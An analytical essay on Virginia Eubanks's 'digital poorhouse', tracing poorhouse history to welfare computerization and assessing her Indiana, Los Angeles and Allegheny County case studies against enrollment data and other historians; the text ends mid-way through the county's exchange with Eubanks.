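# Virginia Eubanks's concept of the "digital poorhouse"

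## What is the "digital poorhouse"?

The "digital poorhouse" is the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's name for the databases, eligibility software, ranking tools and risk models that public agencies in the United States use to manage poor people. The term comes from her January 2018 book, *Automating Inequality: How High-Tech Tools Profile, Police, and Punish the Poor*. It refers to the county poorhouse, a nineteenth-century public institution where people had to live in order to receive relief. Eubanks argues that agencies now use software for much of what they once used the poorhouse for, and she calls the change "more evolution than revolution."

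Many of the programs at issue are means-tested, meaning that they give public aid only to people whose income or assets fall below a limit. (Social Security pensions, which go to retired workers rich and poor, are not means-tested.) The ones that come up most often are Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash; the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps; and Medicaid, which is health insurance. The federal government pays for much of this aid and sets the outer rules, while the states, and in some states the counties, take applications and decide cases. The sociologist Marion Fourcade (2019), in *The Unfeeling State*, describes the result as a "hopelessly incoherent patchwork" with different benefits and criteria from one state, county or city to the next. To apply an income limit, an agency has to ask about income, and usually about the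 household too, so people who claim aid leave a trail of records that other people do not.

### From Troy to the book

Eubanks came to the subject through community technology centers, which in the 1990s tried to give more people access to computers and the early internet. She worked in that movement in the San Francisco Bay Area, then moved to Troy, New York, and continued the work at a YWCA, as she told Sam Adler-Bell (2018) in *The High-Tech Poorhouse*. The common worry at the time was a "digital divide," in which poor people had too little contact with technology and were falling behind. The poor and working-class adults she met in Troy told her this was wrong. They dealt with computers constantly in the welfare office, the criminal justice system and low-wage jobs.

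Eubanks often returns to a conversation from early 2000, when she asked a young mother on welfare, whom she calls Dorothy Allen, about her Electronic Benefit Transfer (EBT) card, the debit card that carries cash aid and food benefits. Lawmakers had hoped such cards would spare people the scorn that paper food stamps drew in grocery stores, according to New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse* (2018). Allen liked the card but said her caseworker went through its records to see what she bought. In the book's introduction, which the Milwaukee Independent reprinted, Allen then says, "You should pay attention to what happens to us. You're next." Much of Eubanks's later argument is already present in this exchange, in which the same card made Allen's life easier and exposed her purchases to her caseworker.

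For about ten years, Eubanks remained cautiously hopeful about what computers could do for poor communities. She grew more worried after the Great Recession, when agencies adopted predictive algorithms and automated eligibility systems while programs for the poor were very unpopular. By January 2013, she was reading archival records about the welfare computers that New York State built in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Poverty & High-Tech Billionaires*, Eubanks (2013) gives her planned book the working title *The Digital Poorhouse: Computers, Public Services and American Citizenship*.

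Eubanks began reporting for *Automating Inequality* in 2014 and traveled to Indiana, Los Angeles and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. She conducted 105 interviews over three years. In each place she first approached organizations close to the affected families, and she also talked to caseworkers, officials and others. The concept therefore describes these systems largely as the people subject to them experienced them. Interviews alone cannot show how the systems treat the average applicant.

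### The essay in *Harper's*

*Harper's Magazine* published "The Digital Poorhouse" in the month the book came out, with a credit line identifying it as an excerpt. The essay opens with trimmed passages from the book's introduction. The outline in Knowt's *Eubanks* shows that it later compares the two kinds of poorhouse and discusses the danger to the middle class. That material appears in the book's last substantive chapter, also called "The Digital Poorhouse."

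Forty years ago, Eubanks (2018) writes in *The Digital Poorhouse*, people made nearly all the major decisions about jobs, mortgages, credit and government services, though they often followed actuarial rules. Machines now make many of those decisions, and except in credit reporting, no "sunshine law" compels companies or the government to disclose how. This affects everybody, but the most marginalized people give up more information when they claim benefits, walk through a heavily policed neighborhood, enter the health care system or cross a border. Agencies use that information to decide whom to examine more closely, which produces more information, "and the cycle begins again." Eubanks calls this "a feedback loop of injustice."

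The loop would operate even if every record were accurate. A poor family would still attract more attention than a rich one that behaved the same way, because the agency has more records on it. In these opening pages, Eubanks describes the loop and offers an example from Maine, but she does not measure it.

In 2014 the administration of Maine's governor, Paul LePage, searched the EBT records of families on TANF and published a list of 3,650 cash withdrawals from machines in smoke shops, in liquor stores and out of state. LePage used the list to suggest that families were buying liquor, lottery tickets and cigarettes with public money, although the records showed only where they withdrew cash, not how they spent it. Legislators introduced a bill that would have made TANF families keep all their cash receipts for twelve months. This is a small example of the loop in which suspicion based on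 records leads to demands for more records.

In the Milwaukee Independent's text of the book's introduction, Eubanks puts the listed withdrawals at 0.03 percent of the 1.1 million in the period. The correct figure for 3,650 withdrawals is 0.33 percent, which is still a tiny share. The episode also took very little technology. A filter on a list of cash machines would have been enough, and no algorithm had to predict or decide anything. The digital poorhouse is at least as much about keeping records as it is about clever software.

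### The definition and its parts

*From Poorhouse to Database*, Macmillan's extract from the first chapter, contains the fullest definition. Eubanks writes that it "deters" poor people from seeking public aid, "polices" how they work, spend money, have sex and raise children, and tries to forecast what they will do. It also "punishes and criminalizes" people who break its rules. All of this produces "ever-finer moral distinctions" between poor people who supposedly deserve help and those who supposedly do not.

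Deterrence, policing, prediction and punishment are separate charges, and a system can do one without doing the others. Deterrence affects people who never get into a program, for instance because the application is so long and so easy to fail that they give up. Policing affects people already in one, whose spending or parenting an agency watches. Prediction concerns things people have not done yet. Punishment affects people who break a rule or miss a step, and it may mean losing a benefit.

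Eubanks treats the sorting of poor people into deserving and undeserving as both a by-product of everything else the digital poorhouse does and an excuse for it. Once officials have decided that some poor people do not deserve help, the country can leave them without it and feel no shame. In a talk reported in Harvard Law School's *Algorithms and their unintended consequences for the poor*, she called this "moral diagnosis." Her alternative is "building universal floors under everyone," which would remove the need to judge who deserves help.

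This definition is awkward because it assumes its conclusion. If punishing the poor is part of what "digital poorhouse" means, software that got benefits to people faster would fall outside the term and could never count against Eubanks's thesis. In EdSurge's *Why One Professor Says We Are Automating Inequality* (2018), she instead defines the term by its components, as an "invisible institution" made up of "decision-making algorithms, automated eligibility processes and statistical models" across many programs. This second definition is more useful because it leaves open what the systems do to people, so evidence can bear on it. In the same interview, she grants that the systems have "great potential" to lower barriers and speed up results. "Institution" is still a loose word, since the county poorhouse had a keeper and a budget, whereas a child-welfare office in Pittsburgh and a housing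 registry in Los Angeles share no management.

The verbs in the subtitle describe most of the same practices. Profiling people means singling them out by their records or the group they belong to. Harvard Law School notes that Allegheny County's database held disproportionately more information on poor and working-class families. A model that uses the database will therefore have more data on them than on families who pay for private help. Policing people means watching how they live and holding them to rules, as Dorothy Allen's caseworker could do by looking at her purchases.

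The clearest example of what Eubanks means by "punish" comes from Indiana, where a woman lost Medicaid after she missed a telephone appointment to renew it. She was in the hospital with terminal cancer, Eubanks told EdSurge. Eubanks says in the same interview that she is interested in impacts, not intentions, so her use of "punish" includes harm that nobody intended. Readers who think punishment must be deliberate will find the word too strong.

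### The spider web

Eubanks compares the digital poorhouse to a spider web that nobody can see, made of "fiber optic strands." Every one of them works as a camera, microphone, fingerprint scanner and location tracker, among other things. The strands reach into a person's past and out to relatives and neighbors, and each can be on or off. "As you go down the socioeconomic scale, the strands are woven more densely," she writes, and more of them are on.

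In Eubanks's account, class affects both how many strands of the web surround a person and how many of those are active. Professional people mostly "only brush against it briefly." Her own example is a health insurer's refusal of her family's claims, which took a year to put right even though she had the time, the knowledge and the employer to fight back. Her family was dealing with one strand, while a poorer family might be dealing with Medicaid, a criminal court and child protective services in the same month. In the web passage, she writes as if an algorithm had certainly flagged her family for fraud. She is more careful in the introduction, where she says she will never know whether the cause was an algorithm or a human error.

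"Together, we spun the digital poorhouse," Eubanks writes, describing it as a web made by everyone, including the middle class, rather than by a single maker.

### How it differs from the brick poorhouse

In a passage that Inside Higher Ed quotes, Eubanks says the comparison with the poorhouse "falls short" in places, since each way of managing the poor suits its own period.

The first difference is that people could see the old poorhouse. It appeared on postcards, and local societies arranged tours. When the poorhouse in Troy mistreated its residents, legislative investigators visited in 1857 and described the cells. Software is much harder to inspect. Vendors and agencies may keep its workings confidential, few outsiders could understand them anyway, and nobody has to tell a person that a system has flagged them.

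Software also spreads faster. New York took about a decade to build 55 county poorhouses, whereas an agency can extend a program to a whole state without building anything. Eubanks worries that this leaves little time to find out whether the program works. She also writes, on page 187 in a passage quoted by SuperSummary, that new technologies settle into institutions and "become increasingly difficult to challenge, redirect, or uproot." That is probably true as a tendency, but Indiana did cancel its contract with IBM, the company that had automated its welfare offices. Eubanks also qualifies the point about cost, saying at Harvard that building these systems badly "is only cheaper and faster at first."

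Eubanks also argues that digital records, unlike the physical poorhouse, have no end. Residents of Troy's poorhouse, which closed in 1954, could in principle leave it behind, but digital records can leak years later or count against someone who has long since changed. She overstates their permanence, since by her own account Los Angeles keeps its information on homeless people for seven years, though that is a long time for somebody looking for an apartment.

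The last difference is that the digital poorhouse deals with people separately. The county poorhouse put very different people under one roof, and Eubanks thinks this gave them a sense of having something in common. She writes that surveillance and sorting "drive us apart as smaller and smaller microgroups are targeted" (p. 184). Two mothers with the same risk score will probably never learn of each other, so they cannot complain together. Her contrast seems right about the present but is less clear about the past, because her pages on the Troy poorhouse are mostly about cells, hunger and theft, and show little solidarity.

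### Why she expects it to reach other people

Eubanks connects the digital poorhouse to what the writer Barbara Ehrenreich called the "fear of falling," the professional middle class's dread of becoming poor. She thinks this dread is reasonable. She told EdSurge that 51 percent of Americans spend some time below the poverty line between the ages of 20 and 64. So many people who now think these systems are for somebody else will one day apply to them.

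She also expects that "systems first designed for the poor will eventually be used on everyone." Governments try out intrusive tools in what she calls "low rights environments," where people can do little about it. In her web metaphor, the strands already hang over the middle class and only need to be switched on. She writes that a national catastrophe or a change of regime might be the reason for doing so (p. 189).

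Eubanks cites as precedents the Nazi regime's use of punch-card machines to identify and track Jews and other groups, and South Africa's use of its 1951 census to build a register that assigned every person to a racial category. In her list of articles, she sums up the *Harper's* essay with the warning that efficient technology has "enormous potential for atrocity" when it is turned on a scorned group without strong human rights protections.

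The history supports that warning better than it supports the prediction. Neither regime tested a tool on a despised group and then used it the same way on everybody. A government can hold records on everyone and still use them mainly against the people it already looks down on. South Africa's register covered the whole population, but the government used the accompanying passbooks to control the movements, work and housing of 25 million Black South Africans.

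## How does Eubanks connect county poorhouses to computers?

Eubanks's history starts with the depression of 1819. The Second Bank of the United States nearly collapsed, wages fell by as much as 80 percent, and half a million people, about a quarter of free adult men, were out of work. In Macmillan's extract, she writes that political commentators worried less about this suffering than about "pauperism," or dependence on public aid. They were especially concerned about outdoor relief, meaning the food, fuel, clothing and medical care given to poor people outside institutions.

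Massachusetts asked Josiah Quincy III, who came from a rich Unitarian family, to study the problem. In 1821 he divided paupers into the "impotent" poor, who could not work because of old age, infancy, sickness or disability, and the "able" poor, who could work but in his view were shirking. Both received outdoor relief, which he suspected was teaching laborers to be idle. He proposed refusing public aid to anyone who would not enter a poorhouse.

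Quincy's plan had some logic. An official cannot easily tell who is able to work, but if the only relief is a bed in a place people dread, anyone who can get by another way will stay out, and the official never has to investigate them. A poorhouse run this way relied on fear and required very little information, so it is an unlikely predecessor of a database.

John Van Ness Yates made the same case in New York. His *Report from the Secretary of State*, dated February 9, 1824, held up Troy's new poorhouse as the model for every county. The legislature was more hesitant. The act it passed that November, reproduced in Inmates of Willard's *1824 New York State Poor House Law*, exempted 38 counties, including Rensselaer, where Troy already had its poorhouse. Most of the state's 55 poorhouses of the next decade stood in counties that the act did not require to build one.

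### What happened at Troy

The Rensselaer County House of Industry in Troy had a 152-acre farm and a stone quarry nearby, where able-bodied inmates worked. Quincy had designed his test to deter the able-bodied poor, but most of the people who lived with its results at Troy were too ill, old or young to do this work.

The county hired the lowest bidder to keep the poorhouse inmates. Justin E. Gregory, the county superintendent of the poor, won the contract by offering to maintain each inmate for $1 a week, and the terms gave him unlimited use of their labor. In 1857 the farm brought in $2,000 from vegetables that starving inmates had grown. Legislative investigators found that year that the poorhouse had shut mentally ill people for up to six months in cells measuring 4½ by 7 feet. They had only straw to sleep on and no sanitation, and in winter the straw and urine froze to their bodies.

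Later reports described further abuses. In 1879 the *New York Times* reported that a "Poorhouse Ring" was selling dead residents to physicians for dissection. An 1885 investigation uncovered the theft of $20,000 from the county's poor department. In 1905 a nurse told the State Board of Charities that a male attendant regularly tried to rape patients. The keeper replied that he had saved the county five to six thousand dollars a year, and the attendant faced no charges.

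One poorhouse in Eubanks's hometown cannot represent all 55, but the treatment of mentally ill people in poorhouses was a scandal across the state. The physician Sylvester D. Willard used questionnaires filled in by county physicians to report on the poorhouses, and his findings persuaded the legislature in 1865 to authorize a state asylum for the chronically insane. This large effort to collect data about poor people was meant to get some of them out of the poorhouse, and Eubanks's history pays less attention to such cases.

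### Scientific charity and the family file

In the 1870s, reformers began to argue that relief should depend on evidence about each family. Eubanks's main example, in Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*, is Josephine Shaw Lowell, a founder of the Charity Organization Society of New York City. Lowell's 1884 book *Public Relief and Private Charity* urged governments to stop giving relief to struggling families. She thought that even modest help encouraged idleness and vice unless someone first investigated the family's morals, and that private charities could provide all the relief if they used scientific methods.

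The method became known as casework. An investigator, who Eubanks says was a police officer, looked into every part of a family's life and checked its story with neighbors, shopkeepers, doctors and clergy. Charities kept files and shared them so that a family could not tell different charities different stories. New York's poorhouses also had to keep records. According to the New York State Archives' *New York State Board of Charities Census of Inmates in Almshouses*, an 1875 law required them to record every inmate and send copies to the state each month. The county superintendents drew up a standard form.

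Eubanks calls scientific charity "at heart a eugenic exercise" that tried to reduce poverty by reducing the number of poor families. She says the movement refused aid to newly freed African Americans and supported limits on immigration. She told Adler-Bell that the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, created the first "big data" set in the United States by sending researchers to draw family trees of poverty and "imbecility." The claim that it was first is doubtful, since the Census Bureau had used punch-card machines to tabulate the whole population in 1890, two decades before the office opened.

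"At heart" also goes too far for the movement's early years. An 1873 article on the Social Welfare History Project's *Our New York State Charities* page mentions "hereditary pauperism" and describes an almshouse with four generations of "prostitutes and paupers." But the writer treats this as a disease that broke out because of how almshouses housed people, and praises reforms that separated different kinds of inmates. Eugenicists later blamed the family's blood and proposed sterilization, so they wanted much the same records as the movement but for different ends.

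### From the New Deal to welfare rights

The Social Security Act of 1935 created a two-tier welfare state. Social insurance, such as old-age pensions, went to workers who had paid in. Public assistance was means-tested and included a cash program for single mothers, later called Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). Eubanks argues that public assistance was stingier because states and localities set the benefits, more punitive because the authorities who wrote the rules saved money by keeping people out, and more intrusive because it had income limits.

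The pension system at first left out farm and domestic workers, which excluded a great many Black workers. Local rules also kept many Black and never-married mothers off AFDC. "Employable mother" rules turned away women who officials thought should be working. "Suitable home" rules turned away women whose households officials disapproved of, and "man-in-house" rules let caseworkers raid a mother's home to look for a male companion.

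Poor mothers organized against this. Bramble's *I am a statistic* describes how Johnnie Tillmon and five friends began organizing welfare recipients in a Los Angeles housing project in 1963. By 1968 the National Welfare Rights Organization had more than 30,000 members. The movement also won in the Supreme Court, which struck down man-in-house rules in 1968 and long residency requirements in 1969. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Court held that before an agency cuts off a recipient's aid, it must give notice and offer a hearing with a chance to cross-examine and an impartial decision-maker. Eubanks stresses that the ruling treated benefits as property, whereas officials had treated them as charity.

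*Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC)*, a federal table of caseloads, shows that the rolls grew from 4.3 million recipients in 1965 to 10.9 million in 1972.

### What she found in the archives

Eubanks told CityLab that she found in the New York State Archives that the state began computerizing welfare in the late 1960s and early 1970s, just as the welfare rights movement was winning. She had expected it to have started in the 1980s, with the personal computer, or in the 1990s, with welfare reform.

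Eubanks writes that "the revolt against welfare rights birthed the digital poorhouse," a line quoted in *Let Them Eat Efficiency* in Issues in Science and Technology. In her account, a recession had begun and many white voters resented the growing welfare rolls, but the courts had barred officials from turning people down in the old ways. So officials commissioned computers to detect fraud and tighten eligibility, which they could present as a matter of efficiency. The new systems also reduced the discretion of caseworkers, who sometimes took the recipients' side. Eight thousand caseworkers had gone on strike in New York City in the 1960s, partly to demand better treatment for the people they served.

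Bramble's history of California supports Eubanks's account of the motive for computerizing welfare. In August 1970 Governor Ronald Reagan's administration set up a secret task force on rising caseloads, costs and fraud, and staffed it mostly with officials "purposely chosen for their lack of familiarity with welfare." It wanted a computer system linking the state to all 58 county welfare offices. California's 1971 welfare law led to the Earnings Clearance System, which audited recipients for fraud. Welfare rights activists challenged the system in court.

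Not everyone in the backlash wanted computers. Freeman, in *Welfare Reform and the Family Assistance Plan*, told the Senate Finance Committee that a national welfare system would be an "irresistible invitation to abuse and ruin." He complained that most cases called for individual judgment, which a uniform program could not supply. He wanted caseworkers to have more of the discretion that automation would reduce.

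### Resemblance and descent

In her history, Eubanks claims that the digital systems resemble the poorhouse, that they descend from it, and that they reduced the welfare rolls. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

The resemblance to Quincy's scheme is real but unsurprising, because any program that helps only some poor people has to decide which ones, whether it uses a ledger, a caseworker or a mainframe. The use of contractors is a more telling similarity. According to Eubanks's notes on a 1973 *Village Voice* article, New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, intervened to keep the businessman H. Ross Perot's company in the running for a $30 million contract to computerize welfare and Medicaid. Legislators had already heard at hearings that the company overcharged on its Medicare contracts. Gregory's dollar a week raises similar problems. One difference is that an inmate at Troy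 gave up their liberty to get relief, which someone with a file in a database has not done.

Eubanks's claim that the digital poorhouse descends from the county poorhouse is easier to defend for its files and rules than for its machines. New York's poorhouses sent forms to the state, charities built up files on families, and public agencies took over casework and the means test. The computers of the 1970s then processed answers to many of the same questions. In a passage of the book quoted by Inside Higher Ed, Eubanks writes that the digital poorhouse keeps people from public resources, as the old poorhouse did, and "investigates, classifies, and criminalizes", as scientific charity did. Scientific charity is the closer precedent because it relied on information.

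Machines entered welfare through Social Security pensions rather than in a direct line from the Troy poorhouse. The historian Marc Aidinoff's paper *The Big Blue Welfare State* points out that IBM punch cards made those pensions possible from the start, while human caseworkers still handled aid to poor mothers into the 1970s. Mechanized record-keeping therefore served the "deserving" tier first, and for decades. McGee's *Please, Mr. Machine, give this to a human to read* adds that in the mid-1960s senior Social Security officials tried to turn their data processing toward President Lyndon Johnson's goal of ending poverty.

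In his 2022 dissertation, *A More Updated Union*, Aidinoff finds a further motive for computerizing welfare in Mississippi. Democrats there wanted to show that a state others mocked as backward could be modern, and to rebuild their party. He agrees with Eubanks about much of the outcome, including "paperless tools to discipline" people and a shift of welfare's cost onto absent parents. But liberals built the system he describes, and their program is hard to reduce to a revolt against welfare rights.

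### Did computers make the rolls fall?

Eubanks made her strongest causal claim in her talk at the book's launch, where she said that people's access to benefits dropped almost immediately after the new technology arrived. By her figures, nearly half of people under the poverty line received cash aid around 1973, about 30 percent did a decade later, and less than 10 percent did by 2018.

The first two match an official ratio of people on AFDC (or TANF, which replaced it after 1996) to people in poverty.

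| Year | People on AFDC or TANF (millions) | People in poverty (millions) | Ratio (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 8.3 | 25 | 32.7 |
| 1973 | 10.7 | 23 | 46.7 |
| 1983 | 10.6 | 35 | 29.9 |
| 1993 | 14.0 | 39 | 35.7 |
| 2006 | 4.5 | 36 | 12.5 |

These counts cover the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The ratio had already fallen to 12.5 percent by 2006, so a figure under 10 percent for 2018 is believable. But the ratio covers only one cash program and leaves out food stamps, Medicaid and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which pays cash to poor people who are old, blind or disabled. The denominator also includes childless adults and pensioners, whom AFDC was never meant to help. Among poor children alone, the ratio reached about 80 percent in 1973, the source of Eubanks's statement that four-fifths of them received aid.

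The second and third rows show a bigger problem. Between 1973 and 1983, the number of recipients barely changed while the number of poor people rose by about half, so the program reached a smaller share of them. Even if the rolls had stayed at their 1973 level, the ratio would have dropped to about 30 percent. The number of families on AFDC rose from 3.1 million to 3.7 million even though the number of recipients barely changed, because families were getting smaller. The rolls peaked in 1993, so Eubanks was wrong when she told CityLab that they began to drop around 1970 and kept falling.

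That is still a serious failure, since a safety net should expand when poverty does. Law and policy explain much of it. Congress tightened eligibility in 1981, and the rolls shrank by about 700,000 people the next year, during a recession. Many states had no AFDC program for two-parent families with an unemployed parent, so a layoff could leave a two-parent family poor but ineligible. Benefits also failed to keep up with inflation.

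The timing also fits poorly with the computer explanation. The ratio began to fall in 1974. In mid-1973, New York was still debating which firms should study the problem and propose a system. California's plan to link its counties had died by January 1973, after the state finance department and several counties objected. Smaller systems were running, and they may well have caused some families to lose benefits. Showing that these systems lowered the national ratio would require comparing places that computerized early with places that computerized late, but Eubanks relies on the sequence of events instead.

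The number of people receiving cash assistance did collapse after the 1996 welfare law, which brought in work requirements and a five-year lifetime limit on federally funded aid. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2018) estimates that 17.6 million people received cash assistance at some point in 1995 and 4.9 million in 2015. The number eligible fell much less, from 21.6 million to 18.0 million, so the share of eligible people who received aid fell from 82 percent to 27 percent.

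This is the best evidence for something like Eubanks's idea of deterrence, since most of the missing recipients still qualified. But the law gave states a reason to shrink their caseloads, because doing so could meet part or all of their federal work targets.

States computerized food stamps and Medicaid as well as cash aid. In New York, the same Welfare Management System calculates eligibility for cash aid and food stamps. Yet the Congressional Research Service notes that food stamps and Medicaid grew in both spending and recipients. If computers alone drove people away, both programs should have shrunk along with cash aid.

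HHS, the federal health department, tracks the share of Americans living in families that receive TANF, food stamps or SSI. That share was 16.0 percent in 1996, 12.5 percent in 2000, 23.6 percent in 2012 and 20.9 percent in 2023. Food stamp receipt also fell to a 20-year low by 1998, so the effects of the 1996 welfare law probably reached beyond cash aid. The growth after 2000 is very hard to reconcile with a general claim that computers shrink welfare.

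In a counterexample from Eubanks's own archive, Perot's company cleared a backlog of about 150,000 Medicare claims in Iowa in 1970 by switching off the computer's safeguards and approving everything. She contrasts this with Indiana, where IBM's call centers cleared their backlog by denying people. Computers let officials and contractors approve or deny cases in bulk, and their choice depended on what they had to gain.

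### Two older histories of relief

Michael Katz's *In the Shadow of the Poorhouse* (1986) tells much the same story as Eubanks up to the New Deal, and shares her view that American welfare never stopped distinguishing between the deserving and the undeserving poor. Katz is less inclined to treat the poorhouse as an effective means of control, because it had to be harsh enough to deter people who could work and kind enough to shelter those who could not, and it could not be both. Outdoor relief, the aid given to people outside institutions, also survived every campaign against it and usually reached more people than the poorhouses did. That undercuts Eubanks's statement that from the 1820s confinement was the nation's "primary method of regulating poverty," though it was the method reformers preferred.

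Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward give a different explanation in *Regulating the Poor* (1971). They argue that governments expand relief when mass unemployment leads to disorder, then cut it back once things are calm, keeping just enough, on degrading terms, to push people into low-wage work. They were not neutral about the 1960s, since they had helped plan the welfare rights movement's strategy. But their theory predicts cuts in the 1970s even without computers. It also predicts a cycle, which fits the rise in the welfare rolls between 1965 and 1973 more easily than Eubanks's "expansion and continuation" of punitive methods since the 1820s does.

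Eubanks puts more weight on the fears of people who are not poor. She argues that the county poorhouse was a response to middle-class worry about industrial unemployment, and that it kept discarded workers "out of sight but nearby" in case employers needed them again. Scientific charity was a response to native-born elites' fear of immigrants, African Americans and poor whites. The digital poorhouse, in turn, is a response to the professional middle class's fear of losing status. Her account of scientific charity is the best supported of the three, given what the movement said about race and immigration. Her account of the county poorhouse doesn't fit the one in Troy well, because most of the inmates there were too old, too young or too sick for any employer to want.

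## Do the three systems she studied profile, police and punish the poor?

Eubanks's history doesn't show what today's software does to the people who depend on it, so she studied welfare offices in Indiana, homeless services in Los Angeles and child protection in Allegheny County. Indiana is the easiest case to judge because it involved what she described to CityLab as "a greedy corporation" and perhaps some bad intentions. Allegheny County is the hardest because its officials meant well and had done most of what critics of algorithms ask for.

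### Indiana

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, set out to modernize a welfare system he called "plagued by high error rates, fraud, wasted dollars" and poor service. State officials distrusted the personal ties between caseworkers and recipients, and one caseworker had helped members of an Indianapolis church defraud the state of $62,000. That December the state awarded IBM a ten-year contract. Eubanks puts its value at $1.16 billion, while *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) puts it at $1.3 billion.

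About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to private call centers. Until then, each caseworker had looked after a set of families and guided them through the whole application. Under IBM, workers took tasks from a computerized queue, and applicants reached a different operator every time they called. Forms ran from 20 to 120 pages. One missing document could lead to a denial for "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility," with no explanation in the notice of what had gone wrong. Call-center workers who fell behind sometimes recommended denials just to make their work look timely.

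The cancer patient who missed her telephone appointment was Omega Young, a 50-year-old mother in Evansville. She had called ahead to explain, but the state cut her off for failing to cooperate. She could no longer afford her medicine, had trouble paying rent and lost her free rides to medical appointments. Eubanks told NPR that Young died on March 1, 2009, and won her appeal the next day. Her family did not blame the state for her death. When Indiana sued IBM in 2010, its complaint described what appears to be Young's case. It also described the case of a deaf woman whom IBM had required to do a telephone interview. But the state had kept the power to make final decisions on eligibility.

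Eubanks counts one million denials in the project's first three years, 54 percent more than in the three years before. The increase is a weak measure of automation's effect because the Great Recession was also driving up applications, and more applications bring more denials under any system.

Wu and Meyer have a much better measure of the effect of IBM's system on enrollment. The system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and 20 more that May. The state then halted the rollout because the system performed so badly, which left 33 of the 92 counties with their old caseworkers. Wu and Meyer used records on nearly 3 million recipients to compare changes in enrollment in the automated counties with changes in the others. They left out the two most populous counties. The comparison assumes that enrollment in both groups would have moved in parallel without IBM, as food stamp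 enrollment had for the previous 18 years.

The table shows enrollment in the automated counties relative to the others.

| Program | How often recipients renew | One year after rollout | Six years after rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | Every 6 months | 24 percent lower | No difference |
| SNAP | Every 6 to 12 months | 15 percent lower | 3 percent lower (not statistically significant) |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4 percent lower | 2 percent lower |

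Losses were larger in programs that required people to renew more often. Among people who were on all three programs just before the rollout, TANF enrollment fell by 11.5 percent over three years, while Medicaid enrollment hardly fell. Since these were the same people, Wu and Meyer conclude that the burden of renewing explains most of the difference between programs.

At the application stage, IBM's system kept better-off people away, which is roughly what Josiah Quincy had wanted the poorhouse to do. New food stamp recipients in the automated counties had incomes 8.9 percent lower than the comparison predicts. At renewal, the opposite happened. People who dropped off food stamps had incomes 7.9 percent lower than the comparison predicts, and more of them were disabled. If the system had mainly removed cheats and people who earned too much, the people who left should have been better off.

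Indiana ended its contract with IBM in December 2009 and brought back more face-to-face help. The case is strong evidence that the system harmed people, and it supports "punish" in Eubanks's sense, which does not require intent. It offers little support for "profile," because IBM's system required the same paperwork from everyone and made no predictions about them. The word "deters," from Eubanks's longer definition, describes Indiana better than any verb in her subtitle.

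### Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had about 58,000 homeless people when Eubanks reported there, and far too little housing for them. Its coordinated entry system started in 2013. Homeless people answer a survey, the answers go into a database, and an algorithm ranks each person on a "vulnerability index" so that the most vulnerable can get housing first.

The survey asks whether people have unprotected sex, trade sex for money or drugs, carry drugs for somebody else, think about harming themselves or others, or have an open warrant. Answering yes can raise their score, so people can improve their chances of getting an apartment by admitting to things that could get them arrested.

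Everyone who takes the survey signs a consent form. To find out where their answers go, they have to request another form, which lists 168 agencies. Under the federal data standards that Eubanks describes, police could get information from the database on an oral request, without a warrant. She seems right to doubt that people can freely consent when getting a home may depend on it.

Eubanks documents a risk that police will use survey answers, but she doesn't report an arrest that began with one. Gary Boatwright, who was 64 and had been homeless on and off for almost ten years, spent close to nine months in jail after he was arrested for attacking a bus. Eubanks says this "wasn't directly attributable" to coordinated entry. She argues that people who wait long enough on the street will probably end up in trouble with the police, since sleeping on a sidewalk can count as a crime.

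The system profiles people, but being profiled as worse off moves them up the line for help. One person she met called it "a gift from god." Boatwright, who never got housing through it, thought the county was "kicking the can down the road," because ranking people doesn't create more apartments. Eubanks accepts that there is a case for setting priorities when housing is this scarce. Her interviews are convincing evidence that people fear the database, but not of how often police use it. The case supports the claim that the system polices the poor only in the sense that officials have the power to use it that way, and it doesn't clearly support the claim that the system punishes them.

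### How Allegheny County scores families

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is used only after someone has called the county's child-welfare hotline. Pennsylvania requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. For other reports, which mostly concern neglect, truancy or parents' drug use, staff can investigate ("screen in") or decline to ("screen out"). The tool is meant to help them choose. In 2017, staff could decline to investigate 11,751 of the 15,768 reports.

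Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) describes how the tool's first version worked. When a screener ran it, a statistical model weighed more than 100 factors for each child, using data from 21 sources, including the county jail, child protective services, and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. The model ranked each child's risk from 1 to 20. A score of 20 meant that a child ranked near the top for risk, not that harm was certain. If there were several children, the screener saw only the highest score.

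The model's designers trained it to predict proxy outcomes, which are measurable events that stand in for abuse and neglect, because the worst cases are too rare to train a model on. The first version predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years if the county investigated, and whether somebody would report the child again within two years if it did not.

Eubanks objects most to the use of repeat reports. By her account of the agency's data, callers are three and a half times as likely to report Black and biracial families, so a model that predicts calls partly predicts the callers' prejudices. The county replied that these reports come from the community and are therefore independent of the agency, which is true but doesn't make them unbiased. The county also argued that foster care is a fair measure because a judge decides and every party has a lawyer. But judges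 rule only on the cases that reach them, and the county's investigations affect which ones do.

The proxies have some connection to real danger. Among children with the top score for foster care risk, 0.65 percent had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 percent of those with the lowest score.

Poverty profiling, as Eubanks uses the term, means singling people out because their use of public services has left records about them. In an invented example, Ann and Beth both drink too much, go into treatment, and leave a seven-year-old alone one evening. A neighbor reports each of them. Ann went to a county-funded clinic, so the county has a record of her treatment. Beth's private insurer paid for hers, and the county has no earlier records about her. The model might give Ann's child a score of 16 and Beth's child no score, even though the two mothers did the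 same things.

The "no score" part of the example is realistic, since the county does not generate a score if it has only basic facts such as age and address. In the tool's first year, staff investigated 49 percent of reports with a high score and 25 percent of those with no score. These percentages do not prove profiling, because the families may have differed in other ways. Screeners could also look up the same records before 2016, so the tool did not create the imbalance, although it did make the records count every time.

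### The exchange between Eubanks and the county

Allegheny County published a response to Eubanks on January 31, 2018. In a summary on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the county's Department of Human Services accuses her of "numerous inaccuracies." Eubanks (2018) replied on February 16.

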